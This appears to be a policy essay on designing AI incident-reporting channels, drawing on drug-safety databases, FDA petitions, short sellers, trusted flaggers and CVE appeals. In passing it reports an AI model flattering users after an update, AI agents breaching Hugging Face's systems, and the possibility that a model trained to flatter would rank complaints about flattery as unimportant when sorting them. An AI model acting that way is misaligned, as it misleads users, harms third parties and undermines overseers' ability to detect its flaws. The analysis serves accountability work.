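| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
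| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of raw entries grew almost tenfold. The estimated number of bad responses grew by about two-thirds, while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. Risk per conversation is the relevant measure of whether chatbots are getting safer, but the total number of bad responses matters more for planning crisis services.

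These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT applied to every chatbot, and the figures for bad responses came from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Ordinary conversations probably went better, so 60 percent may be much too high. Their model gave a 59 percent chance that the risk per conversation had fallen while use grew. OpenAI also supplied the most important numbers, so an independent registry can't easily check whether a product is getting safer unless companies must publish usage figures.

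The choice of denominator can also change which product looks worse. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users and receive 100 reports a month. Users of the first have 10 conversations a month, and users of the second, a companion app, have 100. Both get the same number of reports per user, but the first gets ten times as many per conversation. For a harm that builds up over months, such as dependence, reports per user make more sense. For dangerous medical advice, reports per medical conversation would be better. For an agent that works unattended, the right measure is perhaps reports per task attempted.

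### When the model changes but its name doesn't

In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A registry that grouped reports by model name would have combined reports about versions that behaved differently.

Even a report's date doesn't always identify the version of the model involved. On Thursday and Friday, some users had the old version and others had the new one. On Monday, some had the flattering version with revised instructions, while others had the earlier version back. Two people who reported "GPT-4o" that afternoon could have been describing different systems. After the rollback, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test to check which report was right.

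Unlike OpenAI, an outside registry can't look up which version a user had. Developers could solve most of this problem by giving every version a code, showing it in each conversation and publishing a dated list of changes, including changes to the system prompt. The reporter could then copy the code into the form or attach a link to the conversation. Developers should also publish how many conversations each version handled, because the number of reports alone isn't a fair way to compare a version that lasted four days with one that lasted four months.

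The code would stay the same when a downstream provider changed its hidden instructions. The form therefore needs to ask for the names of both the app and the model when a product is built on another company's model, and both companies should receive the report.

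## Strategic and abusive filing

People misuse reporting channels in four ways. Some file reports they know to be false. Some file true reports to make money, win a lawsuit or hurt a rival. Some send so many reports that staff can't keep up. Others know about a danger and say nothing, because speaking up would harm them.

A false report wastes the recipient's time and can harm a company that did nothing wrong. A true report filed for gain may lead to a fix, but the filer has a reason to exaggerate it or time its release for profit. Mass filing delays other people's reports, even when every filing is accurate. Failure to report a flaw is easy to overlook because it creates no work for the recipient, but the flaw stays in the product.

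False reports can be very easy to file. *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* (Orac, 2008) describes how James Laidler tested the US vaccine database by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report went into the database, and staff later asked his permission to remove it. A plausible false report is more dangerous than an absurd one like this, because nobody would think to ask about it.

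### Drug makers' petitions against generic rivals

Anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take an action or refrain from one. If the petition concerns a pending application for a generic drug (a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug), the FDA must answer within 150 days. Such a petitioner therefore has the highest level of standing, the right to force a decision.

Brand-name drug makers file most of these petitions. They typically ask for more tests or question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate. A company can profit from the delay even if its petition fails. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study that found petitions held up generic versions of the insomnia drug Ambien for 1,225 days. Its maker, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion of the drug in that time, or about $2.5 million a day, though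 it would have kept some of those sales even with generic competition.

Most of the petitions fail. The FDA denied 189 (71 percent) of the 265 it resolved in fiscal years 2008 to 2023, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. It granted 10 and partly granted 58, and the other 8 were withdrawn. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier 2018) reports a denial rate of 92 percent for petitions filed from 2011 to 2015, and 98 percent for those filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right. The two sources may count partly granted petitions differently. Counting them as denials in the FDA's table gives a rate of 93 percent for petitions resolved in 2011 to 2015.

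Bayer filed a petition about its contraceptive device Mirena one day before the patent expired. The timing is suspicious because a company with a real safety concern about copies of its product has little reason to wait until then. ViroPharma sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the filings had no supporting clinical data and that the delay they caused cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

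The FDA can quickly dismiss a petition if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face. Carrier writes that, as of 2018, the agency had never used this power because staff can't determine a company's purpose from its petition and technical objections usually look plausible at first. Dismissing an objection that turned out to be right could also lead to a safety failure years later.

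These petitions delay the FDA's work on others. The law requires the agency to put them ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns, and the agency says it has met its deadlines partly by moving staff off other petitions.

The problem has shrunk, with the FDA receiving only four petitions of this type in fiscal 2023. It judged that none was filed mainly for delay and reported that none had delayed an approval. The FDA thinks it may have helped that it announced in 2019 that it would refer petitions filed mainly for delay to the Federal Trade Commission and highlight them in its reports to Congress. The FDA may miss some delays, though, since Carrier found that it did not count any delay from a petition it answered on time.

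An AI regulator could recreate this problem if it let rivals demand a decision and delayed a product while it considered their complaint. It should be much safer to accept and investigate a rival's complaint but leave the product on sale unless there is evidence of serious danger. US law now takes a similar approach to generic drugs, since the FDA may delay an approval because of a petition only if the delay is necessary to protect public health.

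### Reports that come from lawsuits

Lawyers have a different reason to file, because a large number of reports in an official database can make a claim look stronger, and analyses of those reports may later appear in court as evidence.

Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched the US vaccine database for reports connected with litigation, using words such as "attorney". According to Orac, they found 7 in 2000 and 213 in 2002, excluding reports about Lyme disease vaccine. By 2002, 35 percent of autism reports were connected with litigation, as were 87 percent of reports about thimerosal (a preservative that contains mercury), excluding known allergic reactions. Part of the increase in autism reports came from law firms. The reports weren't necessarily dishonest, since many of the parents probably believed, wrongly, that a vaccine had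 caused their child's autism.

Drug databases have the same problem. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) examined 2,214 US reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to bowel disease. Lawyers filed 88 percent of them, compared with 3.6 percent of reports about all drugs, and their reports made the signal almost six times as strong. In *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues counted 5,278 such reports in data up to 2024. Bowel disease was about 558 times as common in reports about isotretinoin as in reports about other drugs, but they suspect that lawsuits produced much of this difference.

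Two other studies compared the signal from all reports with the signal from health professionals' reports alone. Both used the reporting odds ratio, which is closely related to the proportional reporting ratio.

| Drug and harm | All reports | Health professionals only |
|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir disoproxil (HIV), death of bone tissue | 157.9 | 6.3 |
| Docetaxel (cancer), hair loss | 58.3 | 3.7 |

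In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers had filed 84.5 percent of the 7,027 US reports for tenofovir. The ratio was 6.2 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, where lawyers' reports are rare or absent, though the Canadian figure rests on only three cases. Among Japanese patients with HIV it was 2.75, which suggests that HIV itself explains part of the remaining signal. Litigation therefore seems to have greatly exaggerated the signal in the US reports.

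The professionals' number can also be wrong. Docetaxel is well documented to cause hair loss, which is permanent for some patients. Yajima and Uesawa (2026), in *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, point out that doctors expect hair loss from chemotherapy and may not report it. Lawyers filed 14,720 of the docetaxel reports and consumers 14,148, while health professionals filed only 1,408. The lawsuits probably inflated the signal, but a regulator that listened only to doctors might have underestimated a harm that matters a lot to patients.

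### What 20 coordinated reports can do

Small groups can also create a signal. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 reports about chatbots, of which 1,000 concern one product. Two of those 1,000 are complaints that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, as are 200 of the 99,000 reports about other chatbots. The proportional reporting ratio is about 1, so the product looks ordinary. A rival could raise that ratio by arranging for more people to report that the product encouraged self-harm.

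| Extra reports | Reports of self-harm | All reports about the product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,003 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 22 | 1,020 | 10.7 |

With 20 coordinated reports, the ratio is (22/1,020) / (200/99,000), or about 10.7. Even three might be enough to count as a signal. Chen, Li and colleagues used a common rule that requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the numbers are from what chance would normally produce. Three coordinated reports raise the chi-square value to about 4.3, just above the threshold.

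Hiding a real signal takes many more reports. If 30 of the product's 1,000 reports mentioned self-harm, the ratio would be about 14.9. To bring it below 2, the developer would have to file more than 6,400 unrelated complaints about its own product, or about 1,300 false reports of self-harm involving its rivals' products. Writing 1,300 different complaints would once have been a lot of work, but an AI agent could do it for very little money.

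A registry's staff should read the reports behind a signal before publishing it. If 20 reports all arrive in the same week and none describes a conversation that staff can check, that is a reason to doubt the signal. But a bad update or a news story could also produce 20 reports in a week, so this pattern doesn't prove that the filers coordinated.

### Investors who profit from bad news

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. This gives short sellers a reason to look for problems that a company would rather hide, and to make those problems sound as bad as possible.

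In August 2016 the short seller Muddy Waters and the security firm MedSec published a report claiming that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec had brought the concerns to Muddy Waters three months earlier, and Muddy Waters had agreed to pay it a fee and a share of its profits, according to DOTmed. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 percent on the day the report came out. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reported that University of Michigan researchers had reviewed the claims and concluded that the report did not prove the flaws existed.

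But in January 2017 the FDA confirmed that some of the flaws were real and could let a hacker gain remote access to the devices, though it said it had no reports of harm to patients (Fortune (2017)). St. Jude released a software update. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, noted that the recall or halt in sales that Muddy Waters had predicted had not happened. The report was right about a danger but apparently exaggerated its consequences. That makes it a harder case than the AI-written reports that curl received, many of which described flaws that didn't exist.

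In August 2021 a lawyer for short sellers petitioned the FDA to halt trials of simufilam, Cassava Sciences' Alzheimer's drug, alleging that researchers had manipulated data. The FDA refused the following February. It said that a citizen petition could not request an investigation, but Gaffney (2022) observes in *Want an investigation into data irregularities?* that it didn't name a better channel. The FDA did not rule on the allegations or base its decision on the petitioners' motives, though Cassava's chief executive suggested that the agency was warning stock market participants not to trifle with petitions, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava scores a wins as FDA declines to intervene in petition*.

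In 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about a trial. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, found that a scientist working with the company, Hoau-Yan Wang, had manipulated the results. Neither Cassava nor Wang admitted or denied this. The Justice Department later dropped criminal charges against Wang after jury selection. His law firm, Dykema (2025), calls this a complete vindication. Cassava abandoned simufilam as an Alzheimer's treatment after disappointing trials, Reuters reports. The short sellers had raised a serious concern, but some allegations remain unresolved five years later.

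### How much of this happens with AI?

Nobody can say how often rivals or campaign groups abuse AI reporting channels, because regulators' complaint records aren't public. The lack of well-known cases is not evidence that abuse is rare.

Incentives for strategic filing already exist. One of the groups that tested ChatGPT's parental alerts says its research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Its findings may be accurate, but the drug databases suggest that reports linking chatbots to self-harm could rise as lawsuits multiply, even if the chatbots don't get more dangerous. Analysts should therefore record the dates of major lawsuits alongside the reports.

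A competitor that files a complaint under the EU's AI Act would have much less to gain than a drug maker that could delay a generic by filing a petition, because neither of the EU's complaint channels gives the competitor a right to a decision or takes the product off the market while the complaint is pending. Rivals may still see an opportunity, since fines for most breaches of the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and PPC Land describes a complaint as the cheapest way to start the process.

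### Should motive matter if the report is true?

The case for ignoring motive is strong. A hacker could exploit St. Jude's devices regardless of who made money from the warning. Profit can also pay for investigations that nobody else would fund, much as a bug bounty does. Motive is also hard to judge, as the FDA found, so a rule against bad motives would mostly give recipients an excuse to dismiss critics they dislike. OpenAI, for instance, could say that any group helping with a lawsuit against it was acting in bad faith.

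But people who stand to gain choose what to report and when. Muddy Waters and MedSec published their claims more than four months before patients got the update, which gave attackers a hint and frightened people with the implanted devices. If they had cared only about safety, they could have given St. Jude time to fix the flaws first. Motive can also help predict whether a claim is sound. Petitions filed near the end of a drug's patent failed even more often than others, so an agency with limited staff had some reason to be sceptical of them.

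On balance, a filer's motive shouldn't determine whether staff accept a report or check its facts. It can reasonably affect how much they trust unchecked claims and whether the filer deserves a reward. A short seller's report with a working demonstration deserves attention before a sincere report with nothing anyone can test.

### Testing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness | Main cost |
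|---|---|---|---|
| Named filing | Invented reporters | Many strategic filers use their real names | Loses insiders and dependent businesses |
| Declared interests | Hidden bets and lawsuits | People can lie | Gives recipients an excuse to ignore critics |
| Penalties for knowing falsehood | Deliberate invention | Knowledge is hard to prove | Scares off honest people who are unsure |
| Removal of duplicates | Copied reports | Misses reworded copies | Can merge different victims |
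| Marking reports by source | Campaigns and litigation | Sources are sometimes wrong or missing | Takes more analysis |

Requiring filers to give their names would not have stopped ViroPharma, which petitioned openly. It can also expose critics to retaliation. Cassava sued several of its critics for defamation and later dropped the case. In 2025 a judge allowed those critics to pursue a claim that Cassava knew or should have known it couldn't win the defamation case (Stempel (2025), in *Cassava Sciences must face malicious prosecution lawsuit over Alzheimer's drug*). A reporting channel could reduce this risk by checking a reporter's identity without passing it on, but some employees would still need full anonymity.

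Asking people to declare their interests is less burdensome. A form could ask whether the reporter works for a competitor, has bet on the company's share price, is involved in a lawsuit or filed at someone's request. Muddy Waters disclosed its bet against St. Jude, so readers knew to be careful. But declarations may not deter many people. In 2007 Congress began requiring drug petitioners to certify that they hadn't delayed filing, and Carrier says the number of petitions rose afterwards.

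Penalties should apply only to people who knew a report was false, because a parent who mistakenly blames a chatbot for a child's distress has done nothing dishonest. Even this narrow rule could penalize people like Laidler, who lied to show that a database would accept nonsense. Operators who want to find weaknesses in their reporting channel should let testers register a false report in advance with someone who doesn't handle the reports.

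Duplicate reports are hard to remove. After deleting about 4.1 million duplicate rows from the US drug database, Qi and colleagues still found 1,215 apparent repeats among the 12,392 remaining records that showed when a reaction began. These matched on the drug, the dates, and the patient's sex and country, but some could have been different patients. The risk of merging separate cases is greater with chatbots, since one bad update can give thousands of people nearly the same answer on the same day. Staff should link suspected duplicates and keep the originals, so that they can undo a mistake.

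Marking reports by source seems the best of these remedies, provided the registry doesn't delete the ones it distrusts. In the chatbot example, an analyst who knew that 20 of the 22 reports came through one law firm could calculate the ratio with and without them (10.7 and about 1) and read those 20 first. In *Synergistic toxicity and clinical prioritization of docetaxel combined with nintedanib*, deleting lawyers' reports made some weaker signals disappear, though the main ones remained.

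Reporter labels also miss some of the reports that lawsuits produce. Of Qi and colleagues' 47 signals, 46 remained when they excluded only reports marked as coming from lawyers, but 35 remained when they counted only health professionals' reports. One likely reason is that people whom law firms recruit often file as ordinary consumers. The form should therefore ask whether anyone suggested filing, as well as who the reporter is.

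### Why a downstream provider may keep quiet

Most of these remedies make filing harder, so they can make strategic silence worse. Of the five parties in the earlier example, only the German firm with the app for carers could formally complain about its supplier's failure to disclose a known flaw, and it might sensibly decide not to.

The firm would have to give its name. The European Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but according to PPC Land, the supplier can still see the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for 10 years after closing the file. The German firm might worry about higher prices, slower technical support or losing early access to the next model, even if the supplier never threatened any of these.

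Firms can each have good reason to stay silent about a flaw even when their silence hurts them all. Suppose a flaw costs each of 50 downstream providers €20,000, and a complaint would get it fixed. A firm that complains alone has a 10 percent chance of damaging its relationship with the supplier, which would cost it €500,000. The expected cost of complaining is therefore €50,000, more than the €20,000 the firm would save, so no firm complains and together they lose €1 million. A drop in complaints could therefore reflect a supplier's growing power rather than better models.

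If 10 of the firms complained together, the supplier would find it harder to punish them all. The AI Office could invite joint complaints and look more closely at the supplier if it retaliated. The Office could also start its own investigation from an informal tip, without making the firm a complainant. An engineer at the firm might be able to use the EU's anonymous whistleblower tool, though the supplier might still guess the source if few customers had seen the flaw.

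The supplier needs to see the evidence to defend itself, but it doesn't always need to know who found it. If the evidence is a set of prompts that anyone can run, the AI Office can run them itself and give the supplier those results. With logs from the German firm's customers, it would be much harder to hide the source.

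## Sorting reports and deciding which must be answered

Whether to accept reports from a group of people depends partly on how much work their mistakes cause. Suppose that checking a report takes c hours of staff time, and that staff would be willing to work at most V hours to find one real flaw. If a share p of the group's reports are real, the average report is worth pV hours of work. The group is worth admitting when pV is greater than c, which means that its confirmation rate p must be greater than c/V.

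The work per confirmed report is c/p, the time needed to check one report divided by the share of reports confirmed. Assuming a check takes three hours, staff would work 20 hours for each real flaw at the 15 percent confirmation rate of curl's better years, and 60 hours at 5 percent. A team that thought finding a typical flaw was worth 40 hours of work should have welcomed these reports at first and turned them away once the rate fell to 5 percent, even if the real flaws were just as serious.

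The rule sets a much lower bar for reports of severe dangers. Suppose only one in 1,000 warnings that a model can help someone make a biological weapon were real. Finding it would take 3,000 hours, or less than two years of one person's work, and most people would think that worthwhile. So it makes little sense to set one minimum confirmation rate for a whole channel.

### An invited group compared with the public

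Suppose a developer receives 100 reports a month from an invited group, and 40 of them are real. It then opens the channel to everyone and receives 1,000 reports, of which 80 are real.

| | Invited group | Everyone else | Open channel in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Real flaws | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Confirmation rate | 40% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Hours of checking | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
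| Hours per real flaw | 7.5 | 67.5 | 37.5 |

The open channel finds twice as many flaws but takes five times as much work per flaw. The average of 37.5 hours per flaw understates the work added by opening the channel, because each of the 40 extra flaws takes 67.5 hours to find. A developer that thought finding a flaw was worth 50 hours of work would be wrong to open the channel just because the average is lower than that. Opening it might still be right if invited testers would never have found the extra flaws.

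A quick first look can greatly reduce the work per real flaw. Suppose someone spends five minutes on each of the public's 900 reports and throws out 90 percent of the false ones, but also 10 percent of the real ones. That takes 75 hours and leaves 122 reports, 36 of them real. Checking those takes another 366 hours, so the work per real flaw falls from 67.5 hours to about 12. If the first look caught only half of the false reports, the figure would be about 41 hours. Well-written reports about flaws that don't exist push a channel towards the higher figure, and Stenberg complained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that some AI-written reports took a long time to debunk.

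### When the queue is full

The simple rule assumes that the recipient can always find more staff time. Suppose the developer has only 300 staff hours a month. When only the invited group can report, staff check all 100 reports and find 40 flaws. If the channel opens and staff check reports in order of arrival, without screening them first, they still check 100 reports but find only about eight flaws, a fifth as many. The other 900 reports wait, and another 1,000 arrive the next month.

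Delays begin even before the work exceeds the staff's capacity. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check. If an average of *a* reports arrive each day and staff can check an average of *m*, the average time from arrival to result is 1/(*m* − *a*) days. If staff can check 10 a day, the average time is a fifth of a day when five reports arrive daily, one day when nine arrive, and 10 days when 9.9 arrive.

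A false report therefore delays every report behind it, as well as taking three hours of someone's time. A group can pass the p > c/V test and still do harm by delaying other groups' reports. A ten-day delay may not matter much for a slight bias that has been in a product for a year, but it matters a great deal if an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers.

With separate queues, a flood of reports from one group need not delay reports from another. According to Wei and Heim, the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. The developer in the example could reserve 240 of its 300 hours for the invited group and 60 for the public. Staff would find 32 flaws in the invited group's reports and, with the better version of the first look, about five in the public's.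 That is 37 in total, only three fewer than before, and the developer also hears from people it would otherwise have shut out.

But staff can read only about 120 of the public's 900 reports in 60 hours, so they need some way to choose which ones. They can't rely on reporters' own ratings of urgency, since anyone who wants attention will choose the highest rating.

### Filters, and the honest reporters they exclude

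Many recipients don't limit who may file reports but filter them by their content or by how people send them. These filters can exclude honest people too. For example, a microbiologist might use a chatbot to prepare a lecture and find that it corrects a detail in her notes in a way that would help someone make a dangerous virus. She asks nothing further, because the chatbot might produce the instructions she is worried about. Her report could be among the most valuable the developer receives all year, but it would do badly under most of the common filters.

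Requiring reporters to show how to reproduce a flaw is the best protection against invented ones, because a reviewer can test the report. But this requirement excludes people who saw something once and can't make it happen again, such as a user whose app has deleted the conversation. It also excludes the microbiologist, and anyone who suspects that an AI agent would hack a stranger's computer on request, since proving it could be a crime. Recipients can accept safer evidence in such cases. A tester could show an agent breaking into a computer set up for the test, and the microbiologist could send her conversation up to the point where she stopped and let the developer's specialists continue it.

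Stenberg would like a reporting system that offers rate limits, which stop one person from sending dozens of reports a day, and a minimum account age. But a minimum account age would turn away the microbiologist, who has never needed an account before, and a rate limit would mostly affect researchers who had tested a model thoroughly and groups that file for many people. Neither would do much against an AI agent that can open 100 accounts and wait. Limiting how many unresolved reports a person can have at once, with an exception for urgent dangers, may work better because it encourages people to send their best reports first.

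Reputation systems give priority to people whose earlier reports were right. This favours professionals who file often over an employee or a patient, who may see one serious problem in a lifetime. A recipient can reduce this disadvantage by starting newcomers at the average instead of at zero. For example, it could treat everyone as if they had already filed 10 reports and been right about 1.5 of them, which would give a newcomer a score of 15 percent. One honest mistake would lower that score only to about 14 percent. Someone whose next 10 reports were all wrong would fall to 7.5 percent (1.5/20), and someone who was right about five of them would rise to 32.5 percent. People could still raise their scores with trivial reports, so scores should also reflect how severe the confirmed flaws were.

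Deposits that reporters lose if they are wrong could discourage people from guessing for a reward. At curl's average reward of about $1,150, a deposit of about $61 would have cut the expected gain to zero for a reporter with a 5 percent chance of being right, while one with a 15 percent chance could still expect to earn about $120. In an unpaid channel, though, even a reporter who is probably right can only lose money. Deposits also exclude children and people without much money, and a payment can identify an anonymous employee. The microbiologist would have to risk money on a flaw she had deliberately not confirmed. Unless a third party held the deposits, the organization receiving the reports would also profit from rejecting them.

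Software can sort thousands of reports in minutes, but it may give low priority to reports from people who write badly, are in distress or describe a danger that nobody has reported before. Checking complaints against a company's own monitoring doesn't solve this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If a developer uses a model to sort complaints about that same model, the flaw being reported may also affect the sorting. For instance, a model that training has made flatter people may rank complaints about flattery as unimportant.

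Software should therefore group and rank reports, but not reject them. Staff also need to read a random sample of the lowest-ranked reports, though a small sample is weak evidence about the rest. If they read 100 of 800 low-ranked reports and find none that describe a real problem, the pile could still contain up to about 22 that do, at 95 percent confidence.

Handling reports in public lets outsiders help check them and embarrasses careless reporters. The curl team wants to publish every report after handling it, even if the report is wrong, and its policy is to publicly ridicule people who submit AI-written nonsense. That may deter spammers who care about their reputation, but it could also deter an honest person who is only 60 percent sure. Publicity may also deter people who would have to share a conversation about their health, as well as employees and businesses that depend on the developer.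 The microbiologist's report shouldn't be public at all. A recipient could publish its decision and reasons while keeping the evidence private.

All six filters work badly for dangers that nobody can safely demonstrate, so reports of these dangers need a separate route. The form could ask what the reporter saw, where they stopped, why they think it is dangerous and how a specialist could test it. It could also ask about the reporter's training, which is useful evidence when there is no demonstration. Some people would use this route to avoid the filters, but a specialist could usually recognise an ordinary complaint within a few minutes and move it to the main queue.

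### Trusted flaggers in the EU

Sorting reports determines which ones staff read first, but not what staff owe the people who sent them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, any individual or entity can report illegal content on an online platform, as the European Parliament explains. The platform must tell people who leave contact details what it decided, and organisations with "trusted flagger" status get a faster decision.

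Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rules on trusted flaggers in Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator awards the status. Applicants must show that they have expertise in finding illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year on how many notices they sent, to which companies, about what kinds of content, and what the companies did. Platforms must prioritize notices that trusted flaggers submit within their area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay.

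The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* justifies giving priority to trusted flaggers' notices because they are likely to be more accurate than an average user's. The platform still decides whether to remove anything. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026), national authorities had designated more than 70 trusted flaggers by late May.

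A flagger can lose its status. A platform must inform the Coordinator if it has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of inaccurate, imprecise or poorly supported notices. If the Coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger during the investigation. It can then revoke the status, but must first let the organisation respond. This could be hard on a small charity, which might lose its priority for months because of a platform's complaint, even if the investigation cleared it.

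Article 23, part of which appears in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, covers anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices. A platform must warn them, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider both the number of bad notices and their share of everything the person sent. This protects people who report often, since 10 bad notices out of 500 are much less worrying than 10 out of 10. "Manifestly unfounded" is a sensibly high standard, because an honest person can be wrong about a difficult case.

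Flaggers must be independent of platforms, but they can have other interests. The Commission's list includes several anti-piracy groups and CropLife Lietuva, which represents pesticide makers and reports illegal products. An AI regulator could likewise accept a group with a stake in the outcome if its reports were accurate and its interests were public.

An outside authority also makes the choice, which is better than letting each company choose its own critics. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, summarises research that found 47 voluntary flagger schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. The organisers often chose members by reputation.

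AI flaws would be harder to handle in this way than illegal posts. A moderator can check a post against the law, but may need hundreds of conversations to tell whether a chatbot's medical advice gets worse after an hour. A flagger for AI should therefore have to send its test method and results.

### Petitions to the US road-safety regulator

Anyone can complain to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a car, and tens of thousands of people do each year. NHTSA uses the complaints to look for patterns but doesn't have to investigate each one. A person who wants a decision can instead file a petition that sets out the facts and asks the agency to investigate a possible defect. By law, NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons.

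NHTSA receives only a handful of these petitions a year, although almost anyone may file one. This may be partly because a petition takes real work to write, whereas a complaint takes a few minutes. A rival also gains much less from filing one than brand-name drug makers gained from petitions that delayed generic drugs, because manufacturers can keep selling a car while NHTSA considers a petition.

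In January 2020 NHTSA said it was reviewing a petition about Tesla cars that had allegedly accelerated without warning. Tesla dismissed the petition as the work of a short seller. NHTSA examined more than 200 complaints anyway and, a year later, refused to open a full investigation because it concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Tesla owners got a detailed public explanation, which they would not have had if the agency had rejected the petition because of who filed it.

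The review took about three times as long as the law allows. A deadline can have little effect when there is no penalty for missing it. Petitioners also can't challenge a refusal, because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that courts can't review one. An AI regulator that copied this system should let someone outside the team that refused a petition reconsider it.

### Appeals in the CVE system

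The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities lets reporters appeal decisions. Several hundred organisations may add entries, and many of them are software makers that judge reports about their own products. A reporter who thinks a maker has wrongly refused to list a flaw can take the dispute to the organisation that supervises the maker within the programme, and if necessary to the one above that. This means that no company makes the final decision on whether its own product has a flaw.

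It can also make a trivial flaw look serious. In August 2023, before curl gained the right to judge its own entries, the catalogue published one about a bug that the curl team had fixed in 2019. If a user told curl to wait an extremely long time before retrying a download, it could wait much less time. A US government database that rates CVE entries scored the bug 9.8 out of 10. The curl team asked MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, to remove the entry. MITRE refused but marked it as disputed, and the government database later cut the score to 3.3.

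The "disputed" label is worth copying because a registry could use it to publish a contested report with the objections to it and show readers that the question is still open. For example, researchers disagreed about how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, though neither side had invented its results.

### Receipts, answers and decisions for AI reports

An AI channel could combine these systems by giving everyone a receipt, answering the reports that pass a first look, and letting a few people require a formal decision. The table shows the estimated time this would take each month for the 1,000 reports in the earlier example, excluding time spent on checking, if an answer takes half an hour and a formal decision takes 40 hours.

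| Right | Who gets it | Reports a month | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and a record | Everyone | 1,000 | Almost none |
| Answer with reasons | The invited group, and members of the public whose reports pass the first look | 222 | 111 |
| Formal decision | Vetted groups, petitioners and people who win an appeal | 3 | 120 |

If every reporter could force a decision, the same channel would need 40,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than 250 people. Answering a report takes little time by comparison, because somebody has already checked it and only has to write down what they found. An answer also lets an honest reporter correct a misunderstanding, such as when the reviewer has tested the wrong version of a model.

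The deadline for answering a report should depend on the danger. The EU's AI Act already sets deadlines this way for companies that must report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A regulator could set itself similar deadlines for answering the public.

People outside vetted groups should also have the right to a decision on their reports. Vetting requires a record of accurate reports, which favours groups that work on familiar dangers. The microbiologist, who belongs to no vetted group, should be able to file a petition if the developer dismisses her report, and a specialist could assess it in private. To prevent abuse, a regulator could limit each person to one open petition and give a brief refusal to any that contain no testable claim.

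### Independent investigations of serious incidents

A regulator may be unable to decide on a report without records that only the developer has. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose who would see those records. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, reports that OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research to check its findings and publish their own assessments. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced some concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight* calls for more information about the days between Hugging Face repelling the agents and OpenAI discovering what they had done.

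GovAI proposes that governments require an independent investigation of any serious enough incident or near miss. EU rules don't currently require such investigations, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI would also require developers to keep certain data, make agents easier to trace to whoever runs them, plan how to fix failures and share the lessons. Regulators would check that the fixes had been made. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned whose agent had attacked it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) also conclude from the breach that developers need stronger duties to share information, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

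Aviation offers a model for this. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that airlines, regulators and crash investigators are separate institutions, and argues that without this separation, airlines tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline or change the rules. The law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

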